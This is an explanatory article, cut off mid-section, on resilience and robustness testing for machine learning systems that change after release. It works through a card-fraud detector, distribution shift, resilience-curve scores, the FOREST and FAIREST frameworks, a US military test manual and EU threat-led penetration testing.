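# Resilience and Robustness Testing for Machine Learning Systems That Keep Changing

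## What does it mean to test a system that keeps changing?

Resilience and robustness testing means deliberately putting a system under difficult conditions and measuring how well it keeps working. The tester introduces a disturbance, such as an attack, a fault or unfamiliar data, and records performance during and after it. Testers normally assume that the system they test is the same as the one people will use. But many machine learning systems retrain on new data, learn from cases as they come in, or store notes about earlier cases, so their response to the same input can change after release. These are called adaptive systems.

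Suppose a card issuer has a fraud detector and investigators who can check 100 cards a day. In the release test, on past transactions not used in training, 40 of the 100 cards the detector ranked most suspicious were fraudulent. The issuer is satisfied and switches the detector on, and a scheduled job then retrains it every week. After half a year, the issuer has run about 26 different classifiers under one name but has a test report only for the first.

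The issuer is invented, but the set-up is realistic. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a working system that retrains every day. Frauds make up about 0.2% of its transactions, and the labels arrive in two ways. Investigators phone the holders of suspicious cards and quickly establish whether the transactions were fraudulent. Other transactions are labelled only when a customer disputes the charge, or when enough time has passed without a dispute (a month, say) to count them as genuine. The weekly schedule comes from the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies*, whose baseline trains on one week of data, leaves a week for the labels to come in, and applies the model to the week after. On that schedule, the classifier used in week 10 was trained on transactions from week 8.

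### Robustness and resilience

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international standard's definition of robustness, the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety ...". In practice, robustness is how little performance falls when inputs or conditions change or come under attack.

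Resilience covers more than robustness. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott and Linkov, 2021) defines cyber resilience as the ability to resist and recover from, or adapt to, a compromise. A fuller definition is the ability to resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to adversity while still doing the required job. Kott and Linkov note that a few attempts to measure resilience have concentrated on how well systems resist predictable threats. Hardening a system so that attacks fail is useful, but they call it "not exactly resilience", because resilience assumes that some attack will succeed. Two performance figures, one before the disturbance and one during it, are enough to judge robustness, but judging resilience requires a record over time.

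The fraud detector can have either robustness or resilience without the other. Suppose first that the issuer built it on broad features of spending behaviour and never retrains it. When a new kind of fraud appears, the daily catch falls from 40 cards to 34, so the detector is fairly robust. But it can't recover those six cards without retraining, and if fraudsters later find a trick that cuts the catch to 10, it will stay at 10 until somebody steps in.

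Now suppose that the detector relies on a few narrow patterns and retrains weekly. The new fraud cuts the catch to 12 at once. Labels for the first bad week are complete only at the end of the second, so the first classifier trained on any of the new fraud goes into use in week three, and the catch climbs back to 38. This detector is resilient but not at all robust, and the issuer bears the losses from two bad weeks. Both detectors stay online and answer on time throughout, so an availability monitor would miss the decline, a problem known as silent degradation.

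The second detector recovered through its update path, the route by which new data changes the system. Those updates also made it a different classifier from the one that passed the release test. So an issuer that wants this kind of recovery has to accept that its test report will go out of date.

### When the world changes

A test result can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues interviewed experts in 2022 about assessing AI systems and concluded that an assessment's validity depends on outside conditions as well as on changes to the system. One of their examples is a model that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy dropped from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped.

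Statisticians describe such changes as distribution shift: a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it now meets. Let $X$ be the details of a transaction and $Y$ the correct answer, fraud or genuine. Their joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, sorts shifts by which factor moves:

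- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y|X)$ does not. In December cardholders buy more, and buy different things, but any given purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before.
- Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X|Y)$ does not. A police raid halves the number of frauds, and the remaining ones look just like the old ones.
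- Concept drift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. $P(Y|X)$ changes and $P(X)$ does not. Small supermarket purchases used to be harmless, and now many of them are thieves trying out stolen cards.

Label shift seems the least harmful of the three, but it can invalidate a test figure even when the detector separates the two classes exactly as well as before. Suppose the detector flags 60% of frauds and 0.2% of genuine transactions. Among 100,000 transactions with a fraud rate of 0.2%, it flags 120 frauds and about 200 genuine purchases, so 37.5% of its alerts are correct. If the fraud rate halves, it flags 60 frauds and still about 200 genuine purchases, so only 23% of its alerts are correct.

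Concept drift is harder to deal with, because $P(Y|X)$ is the very thing that a classifier estimates. An extreme case in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* makes the difficulty plain. If every label flipped overnight while the inputs stayed the same, no amount of looking at inputs could distinguish the new situation from no change at all. Without some assumption linking old data to new, learning a robust classifier is impossible. (Usage varies: Dal Pozzolo's group applies "concept drift" to any change in the transaction stream, including the December one.)

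The system can also cause the shift. The textbook gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants start wearing Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. Fraudsters likewise drop a scheme that a detector has learned to catch.

### When the system changes

Some operators retrain the fraud detector on a schedule, and others retrain it when a statistical test detects a change in incoming data. Either way, the old classifier influences the new one's training data, because investigators label only recent transactions on cards that the old one flagged. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat this as a form of sample selection bias. If the current detector never flags a type of fraud, the new classifier can learn about it only from the slow labels.

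Online learning shortens the cycle to a single case. The system makes a prediction, receives the correct answer and adjusts itself before the next case.

Test-time adaptation does not need the correct answers. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, describe it as adapting a trained model to unlabelled data during testing, before it makes its predictions. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, sort the methods by what they adjust: the model, the inference procedure, the normalisation (how a network rescales its internal signals), the input sample or the prompt. Test-time adaptation is attractive because it is fast, but nothing in the unlabelled data directly confirms that an adjustment helped.

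A provider may also update a system without the user noticing. In *Custom fraud models*, the payment company Stripe says it retrains a merchant's custom fraud model as the merchant's products, customers and fraud patterns change. The merchant still receives a risk score through the same integration. Providers of large language models also replace versions from time to time, with "little transparency" about how often, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

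Two problems in particular arise on update paths: poisoning and forgetting. In a poisoning attack, somebody supplies data meant to make a learning system change for the worse. For example, a gang could make small purchases on stolen cards whose owners never check their statements. Transactions that nobody disputes are eventually treated as genuine, so the next classifier learns to accept similar purchases. Forgetting, which can happen without an attacker, is the loss of an earlier ability as a model learns something new. Neural networks are prone to it because new learning overwrites the weights (the numerical parameters) that held the old. A fraud detector retrained weekly can also lose the ability to recognize last December's frauds because they have dropped out of its training window.

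### Four levels of adaptation

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into levels by where the adaptation is stored. The paper is mainly about general-purpose AI, but the levels fit the fraud case well enough.

| Level | What changes in use | How long it lasts | Example at the card issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A classifier that nobody updates |
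| Within a session | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends | A chatbot that helps an investigator through one case |
| Persistent store | Files, notes or records outside the model | Across sessions | A profile of each cardholder's usual spending |
| Weights | The model's own parameters | Until a later update changes them | A classifier that learns from each verdict |

The level depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the system, as the cardholder profile shows. If the profile counts as part of the input, a classifier with fixed weights is frozen. If it counts as part of the system, the same purchase can get a different score in June than in January even though no weight has changed. The tester has to choose the boundary before "same input" has a clear meaning.

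The Oxford Martin essay reserves the term continual learning for changes to the weights, for a practical reason. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights without going back to a saved copy, which also loses everything learned since. For testing, the wider definition is more useful, since a stored note can invalidate a result just as a changed weight can.

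Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new versions from a provider because releasing one is a deliberate, one-off act. The issuer's weekly retraining is a borderline case. It produces a series of versions if an engineer tests each new classifier before it goes live, but if the job runs unattended, the result is much closer to a system that learns in its weights.

### What a release test samples

At time $t$, the system has an internal state $z_t$, which includes its weights, its stored records and any other lasting effects of past experience. Given an input $x$, it draws an output $y$ from the distribution $p(y \mid z_t, x)$. After each interaction, an update rule uses the input, the output and any feedback to turn $z_t$ into $z_{t+1}$. In a frozen system, $z_t = z_0$ for all $t$.

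A release test tries many values of $x$ but only one state, $z_0$. Write $A(z, D)$ for the average performance of the system in state $z$ on data from distribution $D$. The test estimates $A(z_0, D_0)$, and the issuer wants to know $A(z_t, D_t)$. The gap between them splits in two:

$$A(z_t, D_t) - A(z_0, D_0) = [A(z_t, D_t) - A(z_0, D_t)] + [A(z_0, D_t) - A(z_0, D_0)]$$

The first bracket is how much the updates have helped or hurt, measured on today's data. The second is how much the changed world has affected the original detector. Retraining is worth doing when the first bracket is positive and offsets a negative second one. A larger release test gives a more precise estimate of $A(z_0, D_0)$ but no information about either bracket.

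Getting from $z_0$ to $z_t$ requires an assumption. Usually it is what Pacchiardi's group calls "temporal and user invariance", which means that the system behaves the same over time and for every user. This assumption fails for an adaptive system because its behavior changes over time. If each customer's copy learns separately, behavior also differs between users.

A weaker assumption is smoothness, meaning that small differences in state produce only small differences in behaviour. Smoothness alone is not enough, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose performance changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and each update moves the state by at most $\varepsilon$. After $n$ updates the first bracket can be as large as $Ln\varepsilon$, so a year of weekly retraining allows 52 times as much change as one week. The result therefore carries over only if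 performance is smooth in the state and the state stays close to where it was tested. The second bracket still needs its own assumption about the world. Pacchiardi's group doubts that smoothness always holds and proposes evaluating trajectories, the sequences of states and behaviours that a system passes through, instead of a single snapshot.

The issuer can also test the retraining procedure, not just one of the classifiers it produces. The Fraud Detection Handbook describes prequential validation, which repeats the cycle of training, waiting and testing over many past weeks and estimates performance with a confidence interval. The results are evidence about classifiers that have not been trained yet, provided that the coming weeks resemble the past ones, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to change their methods.

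Work on these problems often uses three kinds of evidence, and any report of that evidence must specify which state of the system it is about. In an adversarial test, the tester plays the attacker and searches for inputs or training data that make the system fail. A stress test imposes hard conditions, such as a doubled fraud rate or labels that arrive a month late, whether or not anyone would cause them on purpose. A certificate is a proof or a statistical bound that a stated property holds for a stated system under stated conditions. One example is a proof that no change of less than five euros in the amount can turn an alert into a pass. If the mathematician proved this for the classifier of 3 March, the classifier of 10 March needs a new proof, or an argument that the old one still holds after the update.

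## How is the resilience of a computer system tested against attack?

In a penetration test, the most familiar security test, hired attackers try to break into a system and report how they got in. In a resilience test, the tester assumes that a break-in will succeed, launches an attack that works or plants its effects directly, and measures whether the system still does its job. Beling, McDermott and colleagues (2021), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems*, call this "point defense rather than perimeter defense". They contrast resilience, which concerns how a system behaves once something has gone wrong, with assurance, the justified confidence that a system works as intended and has no exploitable vulnerabilities. Assurance is a static property of the system as built.

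A resilience test must introduce harmful events and measure their effects. Beling and Standard (2022), in *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems*, derive this requirement from the US military's definition of resilience, which concerns how a system copes with such events. They add that testers must take into account whether the system needed a human defender. A system that recovers with an engineer's help may not recover at night, when no engineer is available. Kott and Linkov point out that human responders often need hours or even weeks, which is too slow to help the passengers of a hijacked car moving at full speed.

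Another reason to measure resilience is that, according to Kott and Linkov, more defences don't necessarily make a system more resilient. Each added mechanism can give attackers a new way in, interfere with the other mechanisms, or respond to an attack by disabling software that the system needs. The only way to find out whether a mechanism helps is to attack the system with and without it and compare the results.

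### The resilience curve and its score

Kott and Linkov model such a test on one from materials science, in which an engineer bends a metal sample back and forth until it breaks and uses the number of cycles to predict when a part will fail. In the cyber version, testers give the system a simplified but representative job, apply an attack of a chosen type and strength, let the system keep working, and record how well it does. The analogy is weakest on the strength of the attack, because the load on a metal bar can be measured in newtons but there is no agreed unit for the force of a cyberattack.

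Such a test produces a resilience curve, which is performance plotted over time through a disturbance and the recovery from it. Let $Q(t)$ be performance at time $t$, $Q_0$ normal performance, and $T$ the length of the test. The usual score is the area under the curve divided by the area that an undisturbed system would have had:

$$R = \frac{1}{T\,Q_0}\int_0^T Q(t)\,dt$$

Suppose that $Q$ is the share of card payments that a card issuer's system answers correctly within two seconds, and that it is normally 0.95. An attack cuts it to 0.70 for 6 hours. It then climbs back in a straight line over 12 hours and stays at 0.95 for the last 6 hours of the day. The area has three pieces:

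- 6 hours at 0.70, which is 4.2
- 12 hours at an average of 0.825, which is 9.9
- 6 hours at 0.95, which is 5.7

The total is 19.8. A normal day would have given $24 \times 0.95 = 22.8$, so $R = 19.8/22.8 \approx 0.87$. The issuer lost about 13% of a day's normal service.

Very different days can have the same score:

| Incident | Lowest performance | Time below normal | Performance at the end of the day | $R$ |
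|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack above | 0.70 | 18 hours | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Complete outage | 0 | 3 hours 9 minutes | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Slight slowdown that nobody fixes | 0.825 | 24 hours | 0.825 | 0.87 |

During the outage, no customer can pay. The slowdown is less disruptive, but the system has not recovered at all, and recovery is supposed to be the point of resilience. A report should therefore give the depth of the fall, its duration and the final level alongside $R$. These can also have different causes. In the two industrial case studies and the testbed experiments of *Quantitative Validation of Domain-Attributed Cyber Resilience Trajectories for Safety-Critical Systems*, the depth of the fall depended mainly on how much resistance engineers had built in. An operator who wants a shallower fall may need to spend money on different improvements from one who wants a shorter fall.

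The score also depends on the length of the test, $T$. If the issuer keeps recording for a week and nothing else happens, the scores for the attack and the outage both rise to 0.98, while the score for the unfixed slowdown stays at 0.87. A longer test makes it easier to tell whether a system recovered, but it also makes a serious outage look trivial, so testers need to choose $T$ before they see the results.

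The choice of $Q$ matters even more. If the issuer had measured only whether the system was online and responding, a fraud detector that silently degraded would get a perfect $R$ of 1.

Kott and Linkov tentatively propose the area score and suggest four checks on any such measure. Repeated tests should give about the same value, and so should similar missions. Much stronger defences should raise the score, and much stronger attacks should lower it. A measure that fails a check may still be sound, since a supposedly better defence may have introduced a weakness, but the failure should have an explanation.

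### A measured attack

Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, drew such a curve for a simulated military vehicle. They connected a driving simulation to a testbed of real vehicle control units and wrote a software stand-in for the controller of the engine's cooling fan. The simulated malware stopped the controller from switching the fan off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower and cuts the torque available to the wheels by roughly a quarter. Defensive software monitored the coolant temperature, waited to confirm that the anomaly persisted, and then reinstalled the controller's firmware, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds.

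The group ran the 800-second mission once without an attack and twice with one, starting at 283 seconds in one run and 619 seconds in the other. Fuel efficiency did not begin to fall until 24 and 50 seconds after the respective attacks started, presumably because a stuck fan does no damage until it would normally have switched off. Over the period when the attacked and unattacked runs differed, the area under the fuel-efficiency curve fell by 10.76% for the early attack and 11.42% for the late one. The similarity is encouraging for repeatability, but two runs of one simulated attack are limited evidence.

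The unattacked run was necessary because a vehicle's fuel efficiency changes with the terrain, and a constant $Q_0$ would have mixed that effect with the malware's. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes the general remedy, which is to divide the area under the attacked curve by the area under a baseline curve from a mission with no attack.

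Even with a good baseline, an area doesn't show how much of the result came from a weak attack and how much from a strong defence. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, try to separate the two. They call everything in the system that helps it resist and recover "bonware", as the opposite of malware. In their simplest model, malware destroys a fixed fraction $M$ of current performance per unit of time, and bonware repairs a fixed fraction $B$ of whatever is missing:

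$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = B\,(Q_0 - Q) - M\,Q$$

Performance settles where damage and repair balance. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

$$Q_\infty = Q_0\,\frac{B}{M+B}$$

If $M$ is 0.1 per hour and $B$ is 0.3 per hour, performance settles at 75% of normal. Doubling both rates halves the time it takes to settle but leaves the level unchanged. In this model, the system cannot fully recover while the malware is active. $M$ must fall to zero, as it did when the vehicle's software replaced the infected firmware. To fit the vehicle data, Ellis's group used a version of the model in which malware acts until a switching time and bonware acts after it.

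A tester can also judge resilience by yes-or-no conditions instead of a score. The framework in *RobResilience* (2026), designed for robots and similar machines, uses three: whether the disruption is tolerable, whether the loss of performance is tolerable, and whether the system has a feasible way to mitigate the attack. Eight attack scenarios covered every combination of these conditions that could occur. In one, performance became intolerable and no mitigation was available, and the framework correctly halted the task. Attacks on non-critical devices never triggered the response meant for critical ones. These results show that the software applies its thresholds as designed, but somebody still has to judge whether the thresholds are sensible for each task.

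### FOREST, step by step

For all these tests, someone must first choose which attacks to try and which failures matter. The Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) is a method for making those choices and turning them into testable requirements. It comes from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university research centre that works for the US military.

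FOREST's standard example is Silverfish, a fictional weapon system. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues invented it in *Cyber Security Requirements Methodology* (2018), before FOREST existed. McDermott, Clifford and colleagues later used it to evaluate the framework in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part II* (2022). Silverfish has about 50 ground-based munition platforms spread over 100 acres near a sensitive site. One operator, in a vehicle parked about 150 metres away, watches the field through sensors and a drone and decides whether to fire. An intruding vehicle needs about three minutes to cross the field.

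**Hazard analysis.** The engineers begin by identifying the losses they want to avoid. A *loss* is harm to something people value, such as the death of a bystander. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. A *hazardous action* is a command that creates a hazard in a particular context. Failing to act, or acting too late or in the wrong order, can also be hazardous. A *loss scenario* is an account of what might cause a hazardous action. In one Silverfish loss scenario, a dishonest software developer hides code in the fire-control program that redirects the operator's commands when the system is at a certain location.

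The operations experts on the project listed 11 consequences to avoid and ranked them by seriousness. They did this without help from security specialists, because they didn't need to know how an attack works to know that firing at the wrong people is unacceptable. *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering* (2020) describes how engineers can then link each loss scenario to the unsafe action it leads to, the monitoring that would detect it and the fallback that would remedy it. From these links, engineers can see which scenarios have no monitoring to detect them.

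A sentinel is a component that monitors the system and reconfigures it when something looks wrong. It needs to be far more secure than the system it protects, because an attacker who controls the sentinel can reconfigure everything else. In Silverfish, one sentinel compares the command the operator entered with the command about to go out to the field. Another keeps a profile of normal network traffic and looks for unusual loads.

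**Fallback modes.** A fallback mode, which FOREST calls a "resilience mode", is a separate way of doing the same job that the sentinel can switch to. In a simpler example from Beling's group, a sentinel compares the readings of two GPS units and switches to inertial navigation if they disagree. The fallback has to differ from the original, because an attack that works on a program will usually work on an identical copy. Silverfish therefore has a second fire-control program, designed and manufactured independently of the first.

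When the sentinel detects an altered command, it aborts the firing, takes the main program out of service and puts the second program into self-test. The operator can then try out one or more munitions before activating the second program. This test builds confidence but takes time, during which an intruder may be crossing the field. The sentinel also delays every shot, because it must hold each command until it has compared the two versions. The operations experts had put both wrongful firing and a delay long enough for someone to cross the field in the most serious category. The defence against wrongful firing therefore brings the system slightly closer to such a delay, which is the sort of interference that Kott and Linkov warned about.

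FOREST divides the response to an attack into elements that testers can check separately. Beling and colleagues describe what to consider when testing the first seven elements in the table, and SERC's *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience* (2023) includes retesting.

| Element | What the testers check |
|---|---|
| Sensing | How quickly and accurately the sentinel notices the attack |
| Isolation | Whether it identifies the affected parts, and whether further diagnosis is worth the delay |
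| Options | How many fallback modes exist for each loss scenario |
| Evaluation | Whether those modes are available, and whether operators find them usable |
| Confidence | Whether self-tests and training lead operators to choose modes consistently and in time |
| Readiness | Whether the mission can survive in the fallback mode |
| Execution | Whether the system stays stable after the switch, and how many modes the tests have covered |
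| Retesting | Whether the response still works after an event and later in the system's life |

Sensing can be measured as the fraction of injected loss scenarios that the sentinel detects. If testers inject a scenario 20 times and the sentinel detects it 18 times, the fraction is 0.9. To inject a scenario, testers usually have to change the system from the inside. Many ordinary tests vary only the surroundings, such as the weather or the traffic, but a test of the redirected commands has to tamper with the fire-control program itself.

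Beling and Standard (2022), in *Measurable Requirements for Operational Resilience*, concede that the element requirements "do not measure resilience" but measure components, and that evaluators have to combine these measurements with other test data. Standard and Beling (2023), in *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot*, propose two overall measures: the number of hazardous actions and the time the system spends in a hazardous state. The tester injects a loss scenario and records both, with and without the fallback mode.

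Suppose a Silverfish operator sends six fire commands in ten minutes while the hidden code redirects every one. Without a sentinel, there are six wrongful firings. With a sentinel, there are none, because it aborts the first command, the operator spends 90 seconds testing the second program, and the other five commands reach the right place. But the operator can't stop an intruder during those 90 seconds, which is half the time a vehicle needs to cross the field. The hazard measures report these two results separately, whereas the area under a performance curve would combine them into one number.

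Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove classed FOREST as an essentially qualitative assessment because it relies on expert judgement and does not prescribe the tests. The hazard counts partly address this, but in the pilot they appear as concepts for simulation. The modeller supplies the recovery times as a distribution, and if that distribution is too optimistic, the result will be too. The sentinel also counts the hazardous actions, so any it misses would be missing from the total unless the testers compare its log with what they injected.

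The Silverfish project also exposed a disagreement about how much resilience is worth buying. The attack specialists, who hadn't seen the operations experts' ranking, gave a backup for weapon control the lowest priority. They reasoned that isolating the fire-control software and writing it to a very high standard would make it hard enough to attack. They preferred to spend the money on a second communications network. As a compromise, the systems engineers suggested a sentinel that could detect and block a corrupted command but would have no second program to take over. Nobody worked out the costs, so the project could not settle which design was best.

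### The US military's test manual

FOREST is a research project, but some of its concerns now appear in official procedure. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), Manual 5000.103 of the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), took effect on 25 February 2026 and applies to all the department's systems. Beling and Standard had complained in 2022 that weapons programmes concentrated on compliance with security controls and often tested against attack only after the design was complete, when no time or money was left to fix anything. Under the manual, testing starts early and follows a cycle of test, fix and test again.

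Testers have to generate evidence on whether a system can do the following:

- prevent an attack from degrading functions critical to the mission or to safety
- detect anomalies that an attack causes
- determine the cause
- report enough facts for a responsible person or machine to act on
- enable that person or machine to mitigate the problem, during the mission as well as after it
- recover lost functions and stay resilient throughout its life

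Testers must measure how quickly the system does these things, because one that takes two days to recover is no use on a two-hour mission. Test conditions must be realistically poor, with weak or intermittent connections, and the attackers must use real adversaries' methods to try to disrupt the mission. Testers also examine cascading effects and simultaneous attacks on several weaknesses. Where feasible, representative operators and defenders take part, which addresses the earlier point about human help.

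Several rules guard against wishful thinking. The test team must be independent of the developers. It may not leave out a component just because everybody knows it will fail. It must establish the system's normal performance before the attack and report the versions and configurations it tested.

The manual also addresses how test results become outdated. It lists 11 types of change that testers should assess for their effect on risk. Six concern the system and its surroundings: recurring software releases, architecture modifications, baseline upgrades, new or altered components, new or altered technology, and changes in connected systems and supply chains. Four concern the threat: more capable adversaries, newly found vulnerabilities, new routes of attack, and new techniques. The last is a change in the mission, such as a new performance requirement or a new way of using the system.

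This is a broader view of change than many test regimes take, because a system that nobody has touched can need a new assessment when someone discovers a flaw in it. But the entries mostly describe events that people can notice and date, and none mentions a system that changes itself by learning. A weekly retraining job would fall under "recurring software releases" if its owner treats each new model as a release, but a model that adjusts itself after every case has no release date to log.

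### Attacking a live bank

Threat-led penetration testing takes place in a working bank, whereas the tests described so far mostly use laboratories, test ranges or dedicated equipment. Hired specialists spend months attacking the bank with the methods of the criminals or state groups most likely to target it. In 2018 the European Central Bank published a common procedure for these tests, called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made them compulsory for financial institutions that meet certain criteria. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules on who must test, the scope, the method for each phase, the use of a bank's own staff as testers, and the closing and repair stages.

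A small control team inside the bank plans the test under the supervisory authority's oversight. Almost nobody else in the bank knows about it, and the security staff are not told because they are also being tested. The control team selects the critical or important functions to attack, such as payments, and the authority approves the choice. The test targets the live systems that support those functions, including any run by outside suppliers.

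An outside intelligence firm then studies who might attack this bank and how, and writes scenarios. The attackers in the test, known as the red team, follow these scenarios for at least 12 weeks. They may begin with a deceptive email to an employee and work towards gaining the ability to release payments. If they get stuck, the control team can give them limited help so that the test still covers the later stages of an attack.

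Afterwards, the red team reveals itself, and both sides write up what happened and go through the attack again together. This shows the defenders what they missed and where a different response would have helped. The bank draws up a plan to repair the weaknesses, and the authority issues an attestation that authorities in other EU countries can recognise, so that a bank with branches in several countries does not have to be tested separately in each. By default, tests take place at least every three years, but the authority can shorten or lengthen the interval.

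Kott and Linkov consider red teams "very important" but do not count red teaming as measurement. The attack has no standard strength, and a second team would take a different route. If a bank stops its red team sooner in 2028 than in 2025, the bank may have improved or the team may have been weaker. However, a red team can test conditions that no laboratory reproduces, such as a tired analyst who dismisses an important alert or a forgotten server that appears on no diagram.

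Live testing also limits what a bank can learn about recovery. The red team can show that it could have wiped a payments database, but it can't wipe one that customers are using, so the bank doesn't find out how long rebuilding it would take. The bank needs a copy of the system that testers can destroy if it wants a resilience curve for the loss of a database. Under the US manual, programme managers budget for disposable or restorable equipment so that testers can do real damage.

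### What the methods take for granted

These methods all depend on a known baseline. The score $R$ divides by normal performance, the vehicle experiment needed an unattacked run, and a sentinel can recognise odd traffic only if it has a profile of ordinary traffic. The US manual allows testers to hunt for intruders before a test begins, because a baseline taken from a compromised system would make the compromise look normal. An adaptive system's normal performance changes over time. If a tester measures it in January and attacks in June, the difference between the two measurements reflects both the attack and five months of learning.

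The methods also assume that people can identify changes to the system. One of the US Joint Staff's requirements for surviving cyberattacks, which Beling and Standard reproduce, is that a system report whether its running configuration is the intended one. This is a powerful check for ordinary software, because any difference from the approved copy is a sign of a fault or an intruder. But a model that learns in use differs from the approved copy every day, and most of the differences are legitimate.

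Recovery requires a trusted state to return to. The vehicle's software reinstalled clean firmware, Silverfish had a second program ready, and the Joint Staff's requirements call for restoration "from a trusted source". An operator can also restore a saved copy of a learning system, but that works only if the copy was saved before the attack began. If somebody fed the system bad data for two months before anyone noticed, a backup from last week would have learned from that data too.

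## How have cyber resilience tests been carried over to machine learning?

The most direct attempt is SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), or FAIREST, a Virginia Tech report from the group behind FOREST. FOREST is the method for turning feared losses into testable requirements, and FAIREST adapts it to AI-enabled systems, meaning larger systems that contain an AI model. Peter Beling, one of FOREST's inventors, started the project, and Emma Meno later took it over.

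The project concerns the time between a drop in an AI system's performance and when a re-engineered replacement is ready. When a new kind of fraud halves the share of fraud a detector catches, engineers may need weeks to collect labels and train a better classifier. Meanwhile, the card issuer has to decide which payments to block.

### What FAIREST adds to FOREST

FAIREST has nine elements, each of which prompts engineers to write testable requirements. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a follow-up with nearly the same name, lists eight of them, which correspond closely to FOREST's eight. The table applies them to the fraud detector.

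| Element | What testers might check at the card issuer |
|---|---|
| Degradation detection | How many days pass before anyone notices that the catch has fallen |
| Root cause attribution | Whether staff can tell a new kind of fraud from a broken data feed or poisoned training data |
| Response | Which remedies are ready for each cause |
| Evaluation | Whether those remedies work on current transactions |
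| Operator confidence | Whether investigators trust the alerts as much as they should after a switch |
| Operator readiness | Whether the night shift knows how to make the switch |
| Execution assurance | Whether the switch goes through without blocking legitimate payments |
| Retesting | Whether the remedy still works after 20 more weekly updates |

The elements fall into three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. In the planning phase, engineers work out what could go wrong and what the system should do about it. The response phase runs from the first sign of trouble to the remedy, and the teaming phase concerns the people who have to use the remedy. The ninth element may belong to planning, since most of the other eight matter only once something has gone wrong. The phases needn't run in order. For example, engineers could return to planning after a failed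 retest.

The first two elements are much harder to test in a learning system than in Silverfish, FOREST's fictional weapon. Silverfish's sentinel can check an outgoing command against the one the operator entered, but a fraud detector's output can't be checked until its label arrives. Detection therefore has to rely on statistics, and if the detector catches less fraud one week, that may be chance. Even a real decline can look the same whether it comes from a new fraud scheme or a poisoned training set.

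FAIREST also sorts the disturbances, which it calls "catalysts", into adversarial and non-adversarial ones and describes the attributes of each. Testers can use this taxonomy to design experiments or assess risks. It makes sense to cover both kinds in one plan because operators often have to respond before they know which kind they face. For example, fog or an attacker's laser may blind a camera, and switching to radar is a reasonable first response to either. The cause matters after the switch because an attacker, unlike fog, may react by jamming the radar.

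*FAIR* (Zeng, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts the causes of AI failure in factories by where they start: in the data, in the model, or in the computers and networks that run it. The two classifications are useful together. If somebody has mislabelled 500 training images, engineers should remove those images whether it was done by accident or on purpose. They have a reason to check what else the same person could change only if it was done on purpose.

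### The minefield simulation

The Virginia Tech team demonstrated FAIREST on a simulated minefield that several agents had to cross while visibility fell. Agents using a strategy based on FAIREST hit fewer mines than agents using the degraded model. SERC does not report how many mines were hit, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The comparison also uses a weak baseline. Agents that respond to poor visibility in almost any sensible way, such as slowing down or waiting for the fog to clear, should hit fewer mines than agents that carry on with a model that works poorly in fog. A harder test would compare FAIREST with one of these simple responses and also record crossing time, because agents can avoid every mine by never setting off.

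SERC's description also doesn't suggest that the model learned anything during the crossing. Its inputs got worse, so the simulation tested how a system copes with non-adversarial distribution shift. The report leaves simulated cyberattacks and the choice of a model's threshold values to future work. The simulation supports the claim that engineers can take the method from a disturbance to a measured outcome, but it can't show that another team using the method would get a good result. Beling (2024) describes an earlier exercise with more of the variety needed to show that, in which seven student teams spent three semesters designing ways to clear a safe passage through a minefield with ground and aerial vehicles.

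### Measuring a model under attack and repair

Two other groups have measured resilience in systems that do learn. In *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024) subjected an image recogniser to two generative adversarial attacks, in which software generates images meant to mislead a model. They then retrained the recogniser repeatedly to improve its performance, and fitted two kinds of statistical model to the resulting data.

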